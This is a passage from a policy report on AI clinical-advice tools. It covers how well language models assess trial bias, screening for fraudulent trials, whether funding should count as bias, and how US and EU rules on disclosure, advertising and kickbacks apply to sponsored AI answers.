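The choice of which result to report matters most for switched outcomes. On that question, the model matched one group of human judges 93.8% of the time, but its match with Cochrane's judgments was 20 points lower. If both comparisons covered the same trials, the two groups of humans must have disagreed with each other at least a fifth of the time. That much disagreement about the right answer makes it hard to say how good the model is.

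*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reached a similar conclusion. ChatGPT-4o agreed with human reviewers about the overall risk of bias more often than some pairs of reviewers agree with each other, but clearly less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time. It did about as well as a second human reviewer when judging how investigators assigned patients to groups.

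Newer models have had mixed results on a related task. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* compared GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human raters on 1,423 articles. Agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect, depending on what the raters were judging. The models gave higher ratings than humans did for the validity of a study's measurements. The articles were about teaching, so these figures may not apply to studies of treatment.

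Models also have trouble checking whether a paper reports everything it should. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) concluded that models were not reliable enough to check trial reports against the CONSORT list on their own. For now, a model should probably draft the judgments and quote the passages behind them, and a person should check the judgments that affect an answer. An operator could store the results so that nobody has to judge the same trial again for every question.

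### Screening for trials that can't be trusted

Reviewers who run a standard risk-of-bias check assume that the trial took place as described, so a fake trial can pass easily if its inventor writes down perfect methods. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 26% of the trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* had serious problems of this kind. It also cites a study of 847 systematic reviews that had included retracted trials. Removing those trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and reversed its direction in just over 8%.

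INSPECT-SR is a list of up to 21 checks for finding such trials. The team chose the checks with the help of two surveys of experts and a series of meetings. Reviewers start by looking for retractions and other warnings on the trial or on its researchers' other papers. They then consider ethical approval, registration and recruitment, look for copied text and altered figures, and examine the numbers.

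Some of the checks on numbers are simple arithmetic. For example, if 20 patients each give a whole-number score, their total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05. A paper that reports an average of 3.47 contains a mistake or an invented figure. Software could run this check on every indexed paper that reports the necessary details.

Other checks take judgment, such as deciding whether a small clinic could have recruited so many patients so quickly. In user testing, reviewers took a median of 45 minutes per trial. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people assess each one, so an operator with 10,000 trials would need about 15,000 hours of work. Researchers are studying whether language models can help. For now, an operator might screen only the trials that a recommendation about a drug depends on.

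Reviewers should exclude trials that raise serious concerns and test how much their conclusions depend on those that raise some concerns. This is better than waiting for journals to retract papers. The British guideline body NICE, for instance, reversed its recommendation for a device used in caesarean births only after a journal retracted a trial of the device, although even the trial's abstract contained statistical anomalies.

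Forgers could use the same list to make their fakes more convincing. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the tool to catch and deter many more fakes than it helps produce. The tool has a more basic limit against commercial influence, because it doesn't cover risk of bias, selective reporting of outcomes or conflicts of interest. A company's genuine trial would pass every check even if the comparison drug was poorly chosen and the report was ghostwritten.

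### When the sponsor's trials rank highest

The main objection to ranking by study type is that companies pay for many of the large randomised trials. In the blood thinner example, the company's three reports of its single trial score 0.877, 0.856 and 0.842 on the new formula. The publicly funded study of hospital records, which found more serious bleeding, scores 0.729 and ranks fifth, so a model that read only the top four passages would miss it. For a new drug with no independent review, the sponsor's trials could fill all the top places, and a systematic review that pooled only those trials would rank even higher.

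Dropping the hierarchy would be worse, however, because it would put the observational studies of hormone therapy on a level with the randomised trials that contradicted them. Companies also pay for observational studies, which are usually cheaper than trials. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues wrote *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* for Open Pharma, a group concerned with how companies communicate their research. They ask whether OpenEvidence's preference for guidelines, systematic reviews and late-stage trials might devalue "real-world evidence", meaning studies of patients in ordinary care. If people on the industry side worry that some company-funded studies are ranked too low, the hierarchy evidently doesn't always favour sponsors.

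Counting several papers on one trial as one study and balancing passages by sponsor, both suggested earlier, would fix part of the problem without changing the evidence hierarchy, but neither would recover the results of a withheld trial.

### Should funding count as a source of bias?

Some researchers would go further and have reviewers rate funding as a separate risk of bias. They argue that funding fits the definition of bias because sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often. They also argue that reviewers can't identify and measure every way this happens. Cochrane's own review of industry sponsorship, described earlier, gives this second argument some support.

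Other fields have taken up the idea. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* cites a 2014 recommendation by the US National Academies that the Environmental Protection Agency consider funding when it rates studies of chemicals. According to the paper, regulators should add a separate item for funding, but this needn't mean automatically excluding industry studies.

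In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, Sterne (2013) argued that companies employ skilled people who follow detailed procedures, and saw little evidence that their trials had worse methods or more fraud. Sterne attributed the problem mainly to unpublished trials, selectively reported outcomes and the choice of comparison drug. If seven of ten trials are missing, the meta-analysis is biased, and marking down the three published trials misdescribes the problem.

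Sterne's main example was VIGOR, a trial of Merck's painkiller rofecoxib against an older drug, naproxen. The 2000 report gave a relative risk of heart attack of 5.0 with rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5), but suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The journal disclosed that 11 of the 13 principal authors had financial ties to Merck and that the other two worked there. Both the danger and the conflict of interest were in print four years before Merck withdrew the drug. Readers needed to question the naproxen explanation, and a lower score for the trial might not have led them to do so.

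Sterne also used the example of Tamiflu, which looks less convincing now. Sterne thought it made little sense to call the published trials biased, but Jefferson and colleagues later raised many of the trials' risk-of-bias ratings after seeing the full study reports, so missing trials were only part of the problem.

RoB 2 still has no item for funding. Cochrane's standards make a risk-of-bias assessment mandatory, while addressing conflicts of interest is only "highly desirable". Individual review teams can be stricter. *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis*, a Cochrane review, rated a company-funded trial at high risk if the funder had taken part in handling or interpreting the data, writing the report or approving the final version, or if company employees were the first or last authors or had run the statistics. This rule is based on control rather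 than money, which seems fairer to a company that pays for a trial and then leaves the researchers alone. It depends on honest reporting of who did what.

A newer tool called TACIT is meant to settle the matter by keeping the two judgments separate. Lundh, Boutron and colleagues describe in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* how reviewers decide whether there is "notable concern" about a trial's funders, its main academic researchers and the trial overall. Reviewers also record whether they had enough information to judge, and can then repeat the analysis without the trials that raise concern to see whether the result changes. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* offers reviewers an unpublished version to try.

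This approach would suit an AI service better than a fixed penalty for company funding. The software could answer a question about a drug twice, once from all the evidence and once without the trials that raise notable concern, and tell the doctor if the recommendation changes. If the drug's maker ran every trial, there might be no evidence left for the second answer, and the software should tell the doctor that too.

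## What do existing rules require companies to disclose?

An AI service can set aside trials over concerns about their funders only if it knows who paid for and controlled them. No single law requires companies to pass that information along from the trial to the AI answer. Separate rules cover papers, payments to doctors, software and advertising, and most were written before doctors began consulting language models.

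### Papers and payments

Many leading medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). To count as an author, a person must have made a substantial contribution to the work, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for it. Contributors who don't meet all four conditions, including many hired writers, should be listed in the acknowledgements. Each author fills in a form disclosing all support for the paper, including help with writing, and other relevant ties from the past 36 months.

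An academic who only revised one of DesignWrite's drafts would not qualify as an author under these rules, and a paper that didn't mention DesignWrite and Wyeth would break them. But the rules aren't law, and editors can't search a company's emails. Editors can reject, correct or retract a paper, often after someone else has discovered the problem.

In the United States, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay or give to doctors and teaching hospitals. The government publishes the reports in a free online register, Open Payments, which has also covered nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians since 2021.

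Companies don't have to report payments to a software firm or a public relations agency for its own services, so the register would not have shown the opioid maker's payment to Practice Fusion. Companies can also delay publication of some research payments for a new product until the FDA approves it, or for up to four years. The register may therefore be least complete when a drug is new and independent evidence about it is scarce.

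### Labels for decision-support software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for patient-record software. The programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

A 2024 rule called HTI-1 required certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, to make 31 "source attributes" available to users from January 2025. They included who built the tool, who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it worked, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Simpler decision support already had a shorter list of attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists them as a citation for the advice, the developer,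 the funding source, and the release and revision dates. An honest entry for funding source would have shown users that an alert like Practice Fusion's was sponsored.

The labels had gaps from the start. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC decided not to require software to warn users when another company's tool came without this information. The programme did not cover AI services that doctors opened in a web browser. A label that names a tool's funder also does not show who funded the studies behind the tool's advice.

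ONC's new rule, HTI-5, removes the source attributes for predictive tools and the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC published the rule on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28, as GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still removed the AI label requirement as planned. Reports on the final rule are less clear about whether simpler alerts, the kind Practice Fusion sold, must still show who funded them.

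### Did anyone read the labels?

When ONC proposed the change in December 2025, it argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the labels. It knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, and it saw no sign of the expected benefits. It also thought that removing the labels would encourage innovation. Developers complained that other technology companies sold similar products without the same oversight.

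The California Department of Justice (2026) answered these points in a letter to the health department. It had been asking hospitals since 2022 how they check such tools for racial bias. Many said they relied on sellers' assurances, and that sellers kept important details behind "proprietary walls". The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of a group that promotes such labels, and their ratings don't show whether they read them.

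ONC is probably right that few doctors read the labels while treating patients. But ONC proposed dropping the requirement when it was less than a year old, which left little time to find benefits. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters considered a hospital's purchasing and safety teams the real readers. A better test would be whether the labels changed which tools those teams chose, but nobody seems to have measured that.

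The cost of the labels is also unclear. The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but that total covers every requirement the rule cuts. Developers had also complained about the workload and tight deadlines. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that developers will have more time for what doctors and hospitals need, and that more competitors will enter the market.

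Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold details of a model's design than to withhold a sponsor's name, which would do little to help a rival copy the product. The complaint about unequal treatment is partly valid, but ONC could also have addressed it by seeking the same disclosure from everyone. California argues that ONC's standards influence the whole market anyway because so many hospitals buy certified software.

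From December 28, hospitals that want this information can demand it in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital system may have the bargaining power to get it, but a doctor who signs up for a free service has no such contract to negotiate. Even with a contract, a developer may not answer honestly. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI developer accused of making false claims to hospitals about its products.

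### The FDA's test

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, which can mean that the agency reviews it before sale. Congress exempted certain decision-support software in 2016. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, the agency explains the four conditions for the exemption:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
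- It works from medical information, such as patient records, published studies and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in testing, even if the software is proprietary. But the guidance isn't binding, and a developer may meet the condition in another way. The recommended explanation doesn't include who paid for the software or for the studies it cites.

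A service that cites its sources seems likely to meet the condition, which concerns what the software lets a doctor do, even though doctors may rarely open those sources. A doctor who opened the company's papers on the invented blood thinner could review the stated basis of the answer without learning about a withheld trial.

The FDA expects the medical information to be reliable and "not omitting material information". A strict reading would exclude an abstract that leaves out serious bleeding. But the agency gives peer-reviewed studies as an example of suitable information, so a developer could reasonably assume that a journal article qualifies.

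The exemption also covers software that gives doctors a prioritised list of treatments. If an advertisement moved one acceptable drug from third place to first, the software could still meet that condition. The guidance expressly does not address labelling requirements for decision-support software distributed by or for a drug company, where commercial influence is most direct.

Software for urgent decisions fails the review condition because the doctor has too little time to check its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as urgent. This matters for emergency doctors, whose questions to OpenEvidence were outside their own field more often than those of doctors in any other field.

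Software that recommends treatments to patients doesn't get the exemption, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for some low-risk products. Whether a general chatbot counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, and its developer can say it isn't meant for medical decisions. The law firm Covington criticises the guidance for not addressing AI or consumer tools.

### When a paid answer becomes advertising or a kickback

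US law requires advertisements for prescription drugs to be truthful and to balance benefits against risks. These duties fall on the drug's maker, packer or distributor. If an AI service recommends a drug and none of these companies was involved, its answer isn't their advertisement, even if it is one-sided.

A drug company's responsibility for an AI answer it paid for depends largely on how much it influenced the content. In a 2014 draft guidance on online promotion, the FDA held companies responsible for material on other people's websites if they controlled or influenced it, but not if they only gave money. By that reasoning, a company that paid for first place in an AI answer would probably be responsible for the answer. Companies must also send promotional material to the FDA when they first use it, which would be difficult in practice because a model writes a new answer each time.

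The law is less clear when a company buys a balanced advertisement and the model repeats only the benefits. In the Mount Sinai experiment, models often repeated an advertisement's claims without mentioning the advertisement. Shryock suggests the results may matter to regulators considering how existing rules apply to such answers. The Federal Trade Commission can also use its general power over deceptive practices to act against an operator that disguises advertising as independent advice.

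The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay someone, or accept payment, to recommend a product that a federal health programme, such as Medicare, pays for. The word "recommend" fits an AI answer well, and Practice Fusion's case shows that prosecutors will apply the law to software. But that case ended in an agreement, so no court ruled on when advertising becomes a kickback.

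In *United States v. Miles* (2004), a home health company had paid a marketing firm to take brochures and cookies to doctors' offices. A federal appeals court ruled that the payments were not kickbacks, because the firm was only advertising and had no say in where doctors sent their patients. An AI service does more than deliver a brochure, since it gives the doctor a recommendation, but the doctor still makes the decision.

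The table applies these rules to the maker of the invented blood thinner. The entries are interpretations of the law, and courts have not tested most of them in cases involving AI.

| What the company does | Advertising law | Kickback law |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a labelled advertisement beside the answer | Covers the advertisement | Lower risk if the fee buys only the space |
| Pays for its drug to come first in the answer | Probably covers the answer | Highest risk, and closest to Practice Fusion's alerts |
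| Writes a promotional web page that the AI system summarises | Covers the page, but perhaps not the summary | Probably doesn't apply, since nobody is paid to recommend the drug |
| Sponsors a slanted journal article | Generally applies only once the company uses the article in promotion | Doesn't apply merely because the article exists |

The law is therefore weakest on web pages and articles, even though one-sided text shifted models' answers in the retrieval experiments. A company that wanted to influence AI systems at low legal risk would have good reason to pay for such text.

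### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to regulating what goes into a model. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before they are sold. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties.

| Duty | Who must comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
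| Publish a summary of the training content | Developers of general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025 for new models; from August 2, 2027 for older ones |
| Use relevant, representative data that are as complete and free of errors as possible | Developers of high-risk systems | August 2027 for medical devices in the original Act, reportedly now August 2028 |
| Guard against attacks, including data poisoning | Developers of high-risk systems | The same |

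Smart AI Trends (2026) reports that a deal on May 7, 2026 moved the date when these duties start to apply to medical devices to August 2028. It is a blog, and so a weak source for a legal deadline, but in 2025 the European Commission had also proposed August 2028. Whether or not the report is right, the duties don't yet bind makers of medical devices.

Even when existing rules apply, they may not stop the kinds of influence that matter most. Developers must record where their data came from and look for biases that could harm people's health. But these requirements apply to training and testing data, and it isn't clear that they cover documents a system looks up later. Developers also can't make a dataset complete if a company has withheld its trials. And it would be hard to call a publication plan made up of real papers an attack.

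The public summaries are also too general to show whether a model was trained on a biased paper. In the Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of sites by volume (small companies can list fewer). A summary might show that a journal's website was in the training data, but not which articles were used or who funded them. The Act already makes some allowance for objections about trade secrets, which developers are to take into account when they write these summaries.

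### OpenEvidence leaves Europe

Nobes and colleagues report that OpenEvidence cut off access from the EU and the UK on April 27, 2026. In its notice, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about the treatment of AI systems and named the AI Act "among other rules", according to the Spanish-language article *OpenEvidence*. It also invited users to "make their voice heard", as Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* notes, so the notice was partly an appeal for political support.

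The company didn't say which duty it couldn't meet. The Act's requirements for medical devices weren't yet in force, and the reported deal to postpone them came ten days later. It was unclear whether a service that summarises research for doctors is a medical device, since EU rules usually require an outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions. But the AI Act doesn't apply in the UK. Telecare Aware points out that British guidance had been developing along similar lines, and Craven (2026), in *Recon*, lists new UK recommendations on regulating AI in medicine that September.

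The withdrawal supports the developers' argument that regulation can delay or remove useful products. It is weaker evidence against disclosure rules, because the notice contained no complaint about having to reveal sources or sponsors. Doctors in Europe could still ask general chatbots, whose developers must summarise their training data but needn't disclose who funded the studies behind an answer.
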